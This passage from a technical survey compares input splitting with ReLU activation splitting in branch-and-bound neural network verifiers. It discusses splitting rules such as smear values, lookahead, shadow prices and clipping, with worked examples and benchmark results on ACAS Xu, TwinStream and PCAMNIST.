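The middle term keeps the direction of the slope, and the last term shrinks to a quarter of its size when the box's sides are halved. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use this bound in an input-splitting search on a GPU and add a third-derivative version. They prove that for d inputs and a tolerance δ, the worst-case number of boxes grows in proportion to (1/δ)ᵈ with a Lipschitz bound and (1/δ)ᵈᐟ² with the curvature bound. For four inputs in a unit box, with L = H = 1 and δ = 0.001, their formulas give about 16 trillion boxes with the Lipschitz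 bound and 16 million with the curvature bound.

The improvement requires smooth activations, because no finite H bounds the curvature at a ReLU kink. Wei and colleagues use tanh and train their networks with a built-in limit on each layer's slope, so H grows only in proportion to the number of layers. In their tests on randomly initialized networks, H grew much faster for ordinary networks.

Their networks compute Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controlled system settles down. Such a function must be positive away from the target state and must decrease as the system moves. Wei and colleagues compared their search with α,β-CROWN, the verifier in the tutorial, on the same hardware. The times below are for two-layer networks:

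| System | Inputs | Positive: Wei and colleagues | Positive: α,β-CROWN | Decreasing: Wei and colleagues | Decreasing: α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.31 s | 0.93 s | 0.71 s | 4.39 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | 0.35 s | 2.59 s | 13.3 s | numerical failure |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 0.79 s | 14.1 s | 506 s | numerical failure |
| SCARA robot arm | 8 | 9.05 s | 11.2 s | 9.5 h | internal error |

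The curvature method was faster wherever both tools finished, but on positivity it went from 18 times as fast with six inputs to 1.2 times as fast with eight. The failures of α,β-CROWN do not show how tight linear relaxation is on these problems. The comparison favours the curvature method because Wei and colleagues designed the networks to have small curvature bounds. Their search accepts a result once its bounds are within 10⁻⁶ of each other, so some of its proofs hold only up to that tolerance.

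The decrease condition took much longer because it combines the Lyapunov function with the system's equations and a controller whose output is cut off at fixed limits. The cut-off creates kinks, so Wei and colleagues had to bound the smooth parts separately. Going from six inputs to eight multiplied the time by almost 70, even though for the robot arm they computed derivative limits for each box instead of using global ones. Halving the permitted slope of the Lyapunov function reduced the arm's time from 9.5 hours to 5.1. Some of that saving may come from a looser check, because a flatter function has smaller margins and a fixed tolerance is then larger relative to them.

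*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) also adds curvature bounds to input splitting, using a branch-and-bound procedure from Entesari and colleagues (2023). The paper computes all the second derivatives at a point, scales them, and finds the largest curvature in any direction. For large networks, it offers an iterative method that avoids forming the full matrix of second derivatives, but computing the matrix directly was faster in its experiments.

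## Rules for choosing which input to cut

Every input-splitting verifier needs a rule for choosing which side of a box to halve. The simplest rule is to halve the longest side. Other rules estimate how much each cut would tighten the bounds, and some of these estimates take far more computation than others.

ReluVal's steering network shows how much one choice can matter. Its output, (2x + 3y) − (x + y), must not exceed 20 for x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. With plain interval arithmetic, one cut at a midpoint gives:

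| Cut | Lower half | Upper half | Combined range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x at 5 | [1, 20] | [2, 21] | [1, 21] |
| y at 3 | [2, 16] | [6, 20] | [2, 20] |

Only the cut of y completes the proof. Wherever the cut of x falls, one part still has an upper bound of at least 20.67.

### The longest side

The longest-edge rule cuts the input whose interval has the greatest width wᵢ. It only requires comparing the widths, and here it picks y, whose width is 4, over the other input, whose width is 2. But rescaling the inputs can change which one is widest.

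In ACAS Xu property 3, the distance is the longest side in the original units, at 300 feet, followed by the two speeds, at 240 and 220. If the verifier first divides each width by the input's full range, as given in property 7, the distance becomes the shortest side, although the network and the property are the same. Each speed then covers 20% of its range, the angle to the intruder 1.9%, the intruder's heading 0.7% and the distance 0.5%.

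### Slope times width

ReluVal cuts the input with the largest smear value, Uᵢwᵢ, where Uᵢ is an upper limit on the size of the output's slope in input i. To find Uᵢ, ReluVal works backwards through the network with intervals:

1. Start with the weights of the last layer, which are the slopes of the output in the last hidden neurons.
2. Multiply each slope by 1 if the neuron is on, by 0 if it is off and by the interval [0, 1] if it is unstable.
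3. Multiply by the weights of the layer before and add up the results for each neuron in that layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the slopes refer to the inputs.

The forward calculation has already recorded which neurons are on, off or unstable, so the rule needs one extra backward pass per box. In the steering network both neurons are on, so the slopes are exactly 2 − 1 = 1 in x and 3 − 1 = 2 in y. These slopes give the smear values of 2 and 8 found earlier.

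Unstable neurons turn the slopes into ranges. In the Neurify example, the output is ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y) for x and y in [0, 1]. The first neuron is unstable and the second is on. The slope in x therefore lies in 2·[0, 1] + 1 = [1, 3], and the slope in y lies in −3·[0, 1] + 4 = [1, 4]. The smear values are 3 for x and 4 for y, so y is again the input to cut first.

Wang and colleagues define the smear value in their text using the absolute slope, but their printed algorithm multiplies the width by only the upper end of the slope range. The two versions can disagree when slopes are negative. If x has slopes in [−5, 1], y has slopes in [−1, 2] and both intervals have the same width, the definition picks x and the algorithm picks y. Reversing the sign of the steering output also changes the algorithm's choice. The slopes become −1 and −2 and the products become −2 and −8, so the algorithm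 picks x, the wrong input. Such mistakes slow the proof but don't make it unsound.

Slope ranges can also be too wide to rank the inputs well. The spike from the hardness proof, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back within 1/8 of its centre, has slopes between −8 and 8. Its three neurons have weights of 8, −16 and 8, so when all three are unstable, the backward pass gives a range of [−16, 16]. In a deep network, these errors build up from layer to layer until the ranking depends more on the size of the weights than on what the network does in the box. Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, add that even an accurate limit on the slope can mislead, because the network may reach its steepest slope only in a tiny part of the box.

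### Inputs that need no cut

ReluVal also uses the slope ranges to test for monotonicity. If the slope in an input never changes sign within the box, ReluVal can check only the two ends of that input's interval.

Both slopes are positive in the steering network, so the output is smallest at (4, 1), where it is 6, and largest at (6, 5), where it is 16. Running the network at these two points gives the exact range and proves the property without any cut. The Neurify example also needs no cut. Both of its slope ranges are positive, so its largest output is 5, at (1, 1), which is below the limit of 5.5.

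The test also resolves Hjort and Rezine's example, the larger of x and y on the unit square, which halving alone could not resolve. Both slopes lie in [0, 1], so the maximum is at (1, 1), and a single run confirms that it is 1. The test must accept slopes of zero to do this, which is mathematically safe, although Wang and colleagues describe the test for slopes that are always positive or always negative. The printed smear algorithm never gives a positive score to an input whose upper slope is zero or negative, so it could leave that input uncut forever. A test that accepts zero prevents this by removing the input from the list of inputs to cut.

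Wang and colleagues measured how much each part of ReluVal contributes on ACAS Xu. The figures are reductions compared with a version that lacks the component:

| Component | Deepest branch | Average depth | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations instead of plain intervals | 42.06% | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Smear values to choose the input | 10.65% | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Monotonicity test | 0.325% | 0.497% | 16.91% |

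Smear values were compared with cutting the inputs in a fixed sequence, not with cutting the longest side, so the comparison doesn't show how much slopes help beyond widths alone. The 96.04% saving is also the largest reported, not a typical one. In a full tree, a 10.85% reduction in depth would remove 96% of the boxes only if the tree were originally about 43 levels deep, which would mean trillions of boxes. The monotonicity test saved much less than the examples above suggest it could, probably because large boxes contain many unstable neurons, which make the slope ranges include both positive and negative values. By the time the test applies, the box may be nearly small enough to pass verification without it.

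### Trying every cut first

A verifier can also try each cut before choosing one. BaBSB, a rule from Bunel and colleagues, halves each input in turn and computes quick lower bounds fᵢ₀ and fᵢ₁ on the margin in the two halves. It then cuts the input i with the largest value of

min(fᵢ₀, fᵢ₁).

BaBSB picks the cut whose worse half has the best bound. It computes these bounds quickly, using a linear relaxation that needs no solver. It uses them only to choose the cut, then calls a linear-programming solver to compute tighter bounds for the two resulting halves.

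In the steering example, where the limit is an upper one, the worse half has an upper bound of 21 after a cut of x and 20 after a cut of y. Lookahead therefore agrees with the smear rule. They disagree when the output varies a lot in one input but the looseness comes from another. Suppose the output is 100x plus the spike in y, for x and y in [−1, 1], and must stay below 102. Its true maximum is 101, but linear relaxation gives 108, because it bounds the spike by 8. The smear values are 200 for x and 32 for y. The smear rule halves x three times around x = 1 before it cuts y and finishes, after nine bound computations. Lookahead sees that cutting x would leave the worse half at 108, while cutting y would bring both halves down to 101. It cuts y at once and needs only the original bound and two more, plus the quick bounds for the choice. (A monotonicity test would fix x at 1 first and spare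 the smear rule its detour.)

Bunel and colleagues tested lookahead against longest edge on ACAS Xu. Both versions used the same solver for their bounds and took the box with the lowest bound next, so only the rule differed. On a subset of 20 properties, lookahead reduced the number of subproblems by about a factor of ten. Each subproblem took 1.81 seconds on average, compared with 2.11 for longest edge. The solver calls presumably took most of that time, so ten extra quick bounds added little. They would slow a verifier that relies on quick bounds throughout much more. The test is good evidence that longest edge is a poor rule for these networks, but it included no slope-based rule for inputs, so it doesn't show whether lookahead beats smear values.

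With d inputs, each choice of which input to cut takes 2d quick bounds, which is 10 for ACAS Xu and 1,568 for a 784-pixel image. Each bound also takes longer on a larger network. Bunel and colleagues consider this much computation prohibitive when there are many inputs.

They also mention scoring each cut by its better half instead of its worse one. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a variant of this rule, choosing the cut that produces the best bound in any half, and reports that it worked best for its application. In the spike example, this variant would cut x, since one half would then have an upper bound of only 8. Scoring by the better half makes sense for a tool that estimates how likely a property is to hold, because every box it settles immediately narrows the estimate. Scoring by the worse half makes more sense for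 a verifier that must settle every box.

The same work computes its quick bounds with interval arithmetic. When these bounds are very loose, lookahead can give several inputs the same score, and a program that always picks the first of them may cut one input over and over. The method therefore rounds the bounds to four decimal places and breaks ties at random.

### Predicting the bounds from shadow prices

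Rubies-Royo and colleagues predict the effect of each cut instead of trying it. Their method uses linear programs to find the range [l, u] of each neuron's input. The solver also returns shadow prices, which measure how quickly a program's best value changes as one of its constraints loosens or tightens. The sides of the input box are among the constraints, so the shadow prices show how quickly l and u would change if a side moved inwards.

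Halving input i moves one side of the box to its centre, a distance of Δᵢ. The rule predicts the new ends of each neuron's range as

l′ ≈ l + (rate of change of l)·Δᵢ and u′ ≈ u + (rate of change of u)·Δᵢ,

where the rates and Δᵢ carry the signs appropriate to the side that moves. In later layers, moving a side also changes the relaxations of earlier neurons, so the rule carries the rates forward layer by layer. It then cuts the input with the smallest score

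L(i) = the sum over all neurons of max(0, u′)·max(0, −l′).

A stable neuron adds nothing to the sum. For an unstable neuron, linear relaxation encloses the ReLU in a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), whose area is half of u·(−l). The rule therefore picks the cut predicted to leave the smallest total triangle area. This targets the source of the looseness directly, while the smear value measures how much the output can vary. But the score gives every triangle the same weight, regardless of how much the neuron influences the output. The prediction is also a straight-line extrapolation over half the width of the box, which can be very inaccurate in deep layers.

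Computing the shadow prices takes almost no extra work if the verifier already solves the linear programs. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there can be up to 600 programs per box. The rule would add a lot of computation to a verifier like ReluVal, which gets its bounds from equations instead.

Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared their rule with smear values on ACAS Xu, using the same code for everything else and a limit of three hours per network. The row for property 2 covers the 30 networks on which both versions finished.

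| Property | Boxes with smear values | Boxes with shadow prices | Time with shadow prices ÷ time with smear values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,241 | 4,541 | 0.873 |
| 2 | 799 | 553 | 0.872 |
| 3 | 464 | 164 | 0.361 |
| 4 | 84 | 82 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 491 | 369 | 0.877 |
| 8 | 95 | 245 | 1.215 |
| 9 | 947 | 737 | 0.791 |
| 10 | 105 | 63 | 0.771 |

Shadow prices cut the running time by 64% on property 3 and by between 8% and 23% on most of the others. They also let the search finish property 6 and two more networks for property 2. Both versions ran out of time on property 7. These gains are much smaller than the tenfold difference between lookahead and longest edge. The smear rule in this test may also have been weaker than it needed to be, because it used the largest slope among the five outputs, although the property usually depends on differences between them. An input that raises all five scores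 equally gets a large smear value even though it doesn't affect which advisory is best.

On property 8, shadow prices needed more than twice as many boxes, even though the average depth of the tree fell from 24.1 to 18.3. A deep tree can be small if most of its branches end early, so average depth is an unreliable measure of a cutting rule, including in ReluVal's component table. The network violates property 8 and the search stops at the first counterexample, so the number of boxes also depends partly on the order in which the search happens to reach them.

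### Reading the choice off the linear bound

A verifier based on linear relaxation can also use its bound on the output to choose which input to cut. The bound is a linear function a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + c, which varies by |aᵢ|wᵢ as input i moves across its range of width wᵢ. Computing these products takes almost no extra work because the verifier already has the coefficients.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the annual competition from 2021 to 2025, offers both longest edge and a sensitivity-based rule. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes the latter as cutting the most sensitive input, the one that could improve the bound.

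The Neurify example lets us compare the rules directly on a network with an unstable neuron. Its relaxed upper bound is 1.8x + 2.8y + 1.2.

| Rule | Quantity compared | Value for x | Value for y | Extra work per box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest edge | width | 1 | 1 | none |
| Smear value | largest slope × width | 3 | 4 | one backward pass |
| Lookahead | upper bound in the worse half | 5.5 | 5.29 | 2d quick bounds |
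| Shadow prices | u·(−l) in the two halves | 3 and 4 | 3 and 1.5 | rates for every neuron |
| Linear bound | coefficient × width | 1.8 | 2.8 | almost none |

Longest edge gives a tie, and the others favour y. (The shadow-price rule scores only one half of each cut, so it could also see a tie if it moved the upper sides.)

Rules that use only the coefficients can fail badly, however. In the spike example, Neurify's parallel lines give the upper bound 100x + 8, in which the coefficient of y is zero. The rule would keep cutting x and never cut y, the only input whose cut can help. Csendes and Ratz's condition for interval searches rules this out by requiring the rule to keep cutting every variable. A program can satisfy the condition by giving every coefficient a minimum size, so that a neglected input eventually becomes wide enough, relative to the others, to be cut.

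### Cuts away from the midpoint

All these rules normally cut at the midpoint, which halves the chosen interval but is seldom the best place to cut. If we cut y in the steering example at a point t, plain intervals give upper bounds of 7 + 3t for the lower part and 23 − t for the upper part. Any t from 3 to 4.33 proves the property. The midpoint, 3, is at the very edge of that range, while a cut at 4 gives an upper bound of 19 for both parts. A kink in the network is an even stronger reason to move the cut. Repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1 never produces a cut at exactly 0.3, so a kink there always stays inside some box.

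The verifier can also shrink the box without splitting it. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) does this with the linear bound. A counterexample must satisfy the relaxed inequality, so the verifier can discard any part of the box where the inequality fails. For each input, it sets the other inputs to the ends of their ranges that make the inequality easiest to satisfy, solves for the remaining input and moves that side of the box inwards. This takes a simple formula per input and no solver.

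In the Neurify example, a violation requires 1.8x + 2.8y + 1.2 to exceed 5.5. Since x and y are each at most 1, x must exceed 0.83 and y must exceed 0.89. The remaining box has less than 2% of the original area. In that box, 2x − 3y is always negative, so the unstable neuron is off and the output is at most 5, which proves the property without a cut. This step is a form of constraint propagation, which global optimization already used, applied to a relaxed bound that the verifier would otherwise discard.

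Zhou and colleagues added this clipping step to α,β-CROWN and tested it on three benchmark sets, including ACAS Xu. Running times fell by 14%, 24% and 46%. A more thorough version also uses the same inequalities to tighten the ranges of selected neurons. It was the fastest on one set but took 80% longer than no clipping on another. Clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96% on lsnc, a set of neural-control problems. However, running time didn't fall by more than half on any of the three sets, so the extra work per box offset part of the gain. The benefit was larger on a separate problem, balancing a pole on a cart, where the time fell from 1,602 seconds to 484 with the simple version and 142 with the thorough one.

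Hjort and Rezine choose among neurons instead of inputs. Their tool, DCut, makes slanted cuts by building new axes for the input region from the equations of unstable neurons.

### Choosing the box as well as the input

Some control applications need the whole range of possible outputs, not just a check against a fixed limit. The order in which the tool refines its boxes then matters more, because the tool usually stops after a set time and the computed range is only as tight as the loosest box.

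*Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) avoids unnecessary cuts by first running the network on random inputs and recording the range of the outputs. If the output range computed for a box already lies inside the recorded range, cutting that box cannot improve the result, so the method does not cut it. On a network that models a robot arm, the method used 397 boxes and took 0.14 seconds, while a uniform grid used 16,384 boxes and took 4.4 seconds. The random runs only determine where to cut, so the result is still guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from the input region.

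Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, changed the order of refinement. Their greedy version always cuts the box whose computed range extends furthest beyond the simulated range. Another version first grows a box around an input with a typical output for as long as the box's computed range stays inside the simulated range. It then cuts up only the rest of the region.

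After two seconds of computation on a random network with two inputs, both versions overestimated the area of the output set by 1.8%. This error was at least 79% smaller than that of the earlier method using the same bounds, which came from CROWN's linear relaxation. But the greedy order isn't always better. On a network with one layer of 100 neurons and a budget of 100 bound computations, it increased the error in the lower bounds from 0.0013 to 0.0035. On a deeper network, it reduced the error by two thirds. Replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN had a much larger effect, reducing the greedy version's error on the shallow network from 0.17 to 0.0035.

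Simulation-guided rules are less useful for proving a fixed property, because the verifier can already use the property's limit to identify which boxes need no further splitting.

### Learned rules

Verifiers can also learn how to split from earlier problems. Charon (Anderson et al., 2019) learns its policy by Bayesian optimization, which tries parameter settings and uses the results to choose the next ones. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, object that this approach relies on hand-designed features or prior assumptions and doesn't exploit the structure of the network being verified.

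Lu and Kumar's alternative is a graph neural network, a model that operates on nodes and the connections between them. It treats each input and neuron of the network being verified as a node, passes information forwards and backwards along the weights, and scores every possible split. They trained it to imitate strong branching, a thorough form of lookahead that evaluates every option and takes a great deal of computation. On convolutional image networks, the graph neural network needed about half the branches and half the running time of the best hand-designed rule. A model trained on small networks and easy properties also worked on larger networks and harder properties.

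These gains come from problems with thousands of candidate splits, mostly on neurons, where full lookahead takes too long. With five inputs, a verifier can directly evaluate both halves of each split, ten in all, so learning to imitate lookahead saves much less computation.

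## Experiments that compare the two splits inside one solver

Two verifiers usually differ in much more than how they split. They may compute bounds differently, process subproblems in a different order and use different linear-programming software. To isolate the effect of the split, researchers have to build both kinds into one program and keep everything else the same. Even then, the result holds only for that program's bounding method, and it depends on how well the program chooses which inputs or activations to split.

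Bunel and colleagues published the central experiment of this kind in 2020, using methods typical of that time. They computed their bounds with linear programs on a single processor core.

### ACAS Xu with shared code

Bunel and colleagues wrote a branch-and-bound verifier in Python and ran three versions of it on small networks. All three take the subproblem with the lowest bound next. They use linear programs to compute the range of every neuron and then the margin, and they look for counterexamples by running the network on random inputs. Only the split differs:

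- BaB halves the longest side of the box.
- BaBSB uses lookahead to pick the input to halve.
- reluBaB splits on the first unstable neuron in the first layer that contains one.

The main test used 188 ACAS Xu properties, with a limit of two hours each. BaBSB solved 185 of them (98.40%) within one hour. Reluplex, the best existing tool in the test, solved 149 (79.26%) in two hours, and BaBSB reached that share about 100 times as fast.

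This gap is poor evidence about the split, because Reluplex also uses a looser relaxation and different linear-programming software. Comparing BaB with reluBaB is fairer, since both follow a simple rule and compute their bounds the same way. The difference between them was small, and Bunel and colleagues conclude that the choice between splitting inputs and splitting ReLUs matters little on networks with few inputs. Most of BaBSB's lead over reluBaB therefore came from choosing the right input to split, not from splitting inputs instead of ReLUs.

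BaB and reluBaB may have performed similarly because reluBaB starts in the first layer. Fixing a first-layer neuron cuts the input box along a plane, so early in the search both versions cut the input region, BaB parallel to its sides and reluBaB at an angle.

Bunel and colleagues also measured the average time per subproblem on 20 of the properties. The last column below shows how many subproblems fit into two hours at that average.

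| Method | Split | Time per subproblem | Subproblems in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | inputs, by lookahead | 1.81 s | about 4,000 |
| BaB | inputs, longest side | 2.11 s | about 3,400 |
| reluBaB | ReLUs, first unstable | 1.69 s | about 4,300 |
| Reluplex | ReLUs | 0.30 s | 24,000 |
| Planet | ReLUs | 0.0015 s | 4.8 million |

The three versions with shared code take about the same time per subproblem, so their total times depend mainly on how many subproblems they need. Planet can examine over 1,000 times as many subproblems as BaBSB in the same time, but it solved fewer properties because its bounds prove far less.

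A second set of problems, CollisionDetection, gave a different result. Its network has six inputs and two hidden layers of 40 and 19 neurons, and predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Most solvers finished all 500 properties in about 10 seconds each, but reluBaB was much slower. The likely causes are its crude method for choosing which neuron to split and the time it spends recomputing bounds. Activation splitting alone can't explain the slowdown, since Planet and Reluplex also split on ReLUs and were among the fastest.

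### The missing ReLU rule

The ACAS Xu test covered a simple and a better rule for inputs, but only a simple rule for ReLUs:

| | Simple rule | Better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Input splitting | BaB | BaBSB |
| Activation splitting | reluBaB | not tested |

Bunel and colleagues had a better rule for choosing which ReLU to split, called BaBSR. It scores each unstable neuron by multiplying the relaxation's largest error, −ul/(u − l), by the neuron's influence on the margin's bound, then adjusting the result for the neuron's bias. It splits the neuron with the highest score. A single backward pass scores every neuron, while lookahead would need separate bounds for each one.

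They left BaBSR out of the tests on small networks because it uses looser ranges for the neurons. It was designed for large image networks, where computing tight ranges takes too long, whereas small networks benefit from the tightest ranges available. That is a good reason not to run BaBSR unchanged, but they could have combined its scoring rule with the tight ranges of the other three versions, which would have filled the empty cell in the table.

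The experiment therefore shows that input splitting with lookahead beats a naive form of activation splitting on ACAS Xu. It doesn't show whether input splitting with lookahead also beats a good form. The choice of neuron matters on these networks. *Learning to Split* (2025) trains a rule for choosing ReLUs with reinforcement learning, and on ACAS Xu this rule did better than the other ReLU rules in the paper's tests.

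### Recomputing the bounds after a cut

Much of the improvement over earlier tools came from recomputing every neuron's range after each split. Planet and reluBaB both split on ReLUs without ranking them, and they use the same linear relaxation. The main difference is that Planet builds its relaxation once, while reluBaB rebuilds it for every subproblem. reluBaB therefore takes over 1,000 times as long per subproblem, but it solved many more ACAS Xu properties.

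The spike from the hardness proof shows what happens without this step. It is the function

8·ReLU(y + 1/8) − 16·ReLU(y) + 8·ReLU(y − 1/8)

for y in [−1, 1], and its true maximum is 1. For the whole interval, linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 8. Now cut the interval at zero:

1. Suppose the verifier narrows the interval for y but keeps the old lines. The upper lines of the first and third neurons, multiplied by their weights, add up to 8(y + 1). At y = 0 this is 8, and the middle neuron contributes nothing there. Both halves include y = 0, so both still have a bound of 8.
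2. Suppose the verifier recomputes the ranges instead. On [0, 1], the first two neurons are always on, so they need no relaxation. The third neuron's upper line becomes 7y/8, and the bound becomes 8y + 1 − 16y + 7y = 1 − y, which is at most 1. The bound for the other half is also 1.

Further cuts would not help with the old lines either, because every box that touches zero would keep its bound of 8. Bunel and colleagues saw a similar effect when they repeatedly shrank a box around the point with the smallest margin. Rebuilding the relaxation gave tighter bounds than keeping the old one, and the difference was larger on an ACAS Xu network than on the shallower CollisionDetection network.

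Input cuts benefit from this recomputation because they can narrow the ranges in every layer, and narrower ranges in one layer tighten the relaxation of the next. A linear program can carry the constraint from a split on a deep neuron back to earlier layers, but a method that only passes ranges forward cannot. reluBaB avoids part of this problem by splitting in the earliest layer it can.

Linear programs make the recomputation slow, so current verifiers mostly use linear relaxation on a GPU instead.

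Neuron splits are harder to use with this faster method because they may need an extra step that input splits don't. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that linear relaxation bounds each neuron separately, so fixing one neuron may not tighten the other bounds unless the verifier adds the constraint with Lagrange multipliers and optimizes the multipliers.

The clipping method of Zhou and colleagues reduces this difference. When the verifier fixes a neuron as on, the upper linear bound on that neuron's input must be at least zero. This gives an inequality in the network's inputs that the verifier can use to trim the box, and the smaller box can tighten the ranges in every layer, including those before the split. The more thorough form of clipping runs about 880 times as fast as Gurobi, the linear-programming solver behind BaB and reluBaB, with comparable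 accuracy. Input splitting's advantage in recomputing bounds is therefore probably smaller now than it was in 2020.

### TwinStream: few inputs, but input splitting does worst

Bunel and colleagues built another set of 81 problems, called TwinStream, to test networks with strongly correlated neurons. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller network with random weights, and both copies receive the same inputs. The last layer subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a constant m. The two outputs always cancel, so the network outputs m for every input, and the task is to prove that its output is positive.

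The networks have 5, 10 or 25 inputs, and each copy has 5, 10 or 25 neurons per layer. BaB and BaBSB did worst of all the methods, even though many of the networks look like good candidates for input splitting because of their size. MIPplanet did best. It passes the whole problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program with a variable for each ReLU that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, so Gurobi also branches on the states of neurons.

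A version with one neuron per copy is small enough to work through by hand. Let the output be

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + m,

with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Each neuron's input lies in [−2, 2]. Linear relaxation encloses the two neurons separately, so where x₁ + x₂ = 0 it allows the first to output 0 and the second to output 1. The lower bound is therefore m − 1.

Activation splitting needs one split. If the first neuron is on, then x₁ + x₂ is at least zero, so the second neuron is on too and the two cancel exactly. If the first neuron is off, the second is off too, and they still cancel exactly. Both cases give a bound of m, however small m is.

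Input splitting has to cut along the whole diagonal where the neurons switch. The relaxation is exact on boxes away from this line, but a square of side s centred on it has a bound of only m − s/2. Smaller margins therefore need more boxes along the line:

| Margin m | Boxes left along the diagonal | Cases with activation splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1,024 | 2 |

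With more inputs, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane and crosses many more boxes. If the verifier cuts each of d inputs into N pieces, the boundary crosses roughly Nᵈ⁻¹ of the Nᵈ boxes. A network with many neurons has many such boundaries running in different directions.

The constant output makes the problem worse, as in Lipschitz search, because no part of the region has a wider margin to compensate for loose bounds.

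Activation splitting also needs a suitable splitting rule and bounding method on these networks. BaBSR and reluBaB did worst among the methods that split on ReLUs. BaBSR estimates the gain from fixing one neuron as if all the others stayed the same, but in these networks fixing a neuron also fixes its twin. reluBaB did poorly mainly because its linear programs took so long to solve. BaBSRL, a compromise that uses linear programs only for the layer before the chosen neuron, did better than both.

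Bunel and colleagues concede that TwinStream may not represent real uses, since its weights are random. But some practical problems do involve two copies of a network. Relational verification compares two runs, for example to prove that similar inputs get similar outputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) splits on the difference between a neuron's values in the two runs. On ACAS Xu this solved 67 problems, compared with 9 and 12 for splits on individual neurons. The test did not include input splitting, but it shows how much a split can gain by using the relationship between paired neurons.

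### PCAMNIST: from 5 inputs to 784

TwinStream has at most 25 inputs. Bunel and colleagues trained the PCAMNIST networks to test a wider range of input sizes. These networks decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Their inputs are the image's first k principal components rather than its pixels. These components are numbers chosen to capture as much as possible of how the images differ. The basic network has 10 inputs and four layers of 25 neurons. For one series of problems, they kept the layers the same and used 5, 10, 25, 100, 500 or 784 inputs.

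More inputs made the problem harder for almost every method, including those that split on ReLUs. The number of hidden neurons stayed at 100, so the slowdown cannot come from having more neurons to split. Part of it may come from an increase in the number of possible on/off patterns. By the formula for hyperplanes, a first layer of 25 neurons can have at most 68,406 patterns with 5 inputs and about 33.6 million with 25. Going beyond 25 inputs doesn't raise this limit, but it can still widen the ranges of neurons and leave more of them unstable.

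These results therefore don't isolate a weakness of input splitting. Bunel and colleagues take the similar trends as a sign that hard problems are hard for any solver. The evidence is also limited, since the whole PCAMNIST set has only 27 problems and the series has only one network for each number of inputs. Test accuracy was 87.3% for the network with 5 inputs and 98.6% for the one with 784, so differences in running time may partly reflect what the networks learned. Bunel and colleagues advise caution in generalizing from the set.

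The PCAMNIST test included BaBSR, the rule missing from the ACAS Xu test. Over the whole set, BaBSR performed best on the easier problems, but MIPplanet did better on the harder ones. Both methods branch on ReLU states, and most of these networks have only 10 inputs. This slightly strengthens the suspicion that a better ReLU rule would have narrowed BaBSB's lead on ACAS Xu, although ACAS Xu has half as many inputs and three times as many neurons.

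### Comparisons since 2020

Later work has compared the two splits using faster bounds, though often on somewhat different tasks. *PREMAP* (2024), the preimage framework mentioned earlier, approximates its target set of inputs with polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. Users can switch between input and ReLU splitting without changing the rest of the algorithm. On control networks with few inputs, input splitting needed fewer refinement rounds and produced fewer polytopes, because one cut through the input region can stabilize several neurons.

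This result is consistent with the argument for input splitting on small problems, but the task is less demanding than verification. *PREMAP* can stop once its polytopes cover, say, 75% of the set, leaving difficult boxes near the boundary unresolved, whereas a verifier has to resolve all of them. For questions about what share of a region satisfies a property, *PREMAP* proves completeness only for ReLU splitting.

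Akinwande and colleagues tested another alternative to input splitting in CLIPPER, a verifier for neural networks that control moving systems. CLIPPER treats all the time steps as a single calculation and bounds where the system can end up. One version splits only the box of starting states, which is ordinary input splitting. The other can also split the range of a state at a later time step, so some of its splits fall inside the calculation. Both versions stopped after 96 subproblems.

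| System | Cuts | Time | Volume of the final box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 4 state variables | starting states only | 86.1 s | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unicycle, 4 state variables | later states too | 107.9 s | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control, 6 state variables | starting states only | 2,272 s | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude control, 6 state variables | later states too | 2,619 s | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

Allowing later cuts reduced the volume by 27% and 40%. Because volume is the product of four or six side widths, the sides became only about 8% shorter on average. The runs also took 25% and 15% longer, and input splitting might have closed some of the gap with the same time. CLIPPER can also split on neurons, but this comparison does not measure the effect of neuron splits.

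NeuralSAT, a verifier built around ReLU splitting, also implements input splitting to deal quickly with small problems such as ACAS Xu, according to *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023). This suggests that its developers found input splitting useful there, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

### What the choice depends on besides the number of inputs

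The width of the input box matters as well as its number of sides. *PREMAP* used input splitting on the same control networks while widening the interval of one input. To cover 75% of the target set from the inside, it needed:

| Network | Width of the interval | Polytopes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 25 | 13.3 s |
| Cartpole | 1.5 | 42 | 19.7 s |
| Cartpole | 2 | 66 | 30.6 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 0.2 | 211 | 183 s |
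| Dubinsrejoin | 0.4 | 409 | 324 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 0.6 | 677 | 590 s |

The number of polytopes grew roughly in proportion to the width, or slightly faster. Widening several inputs at once would probably multiply these increases, so a box with few inputs can still be too large for input splitting.

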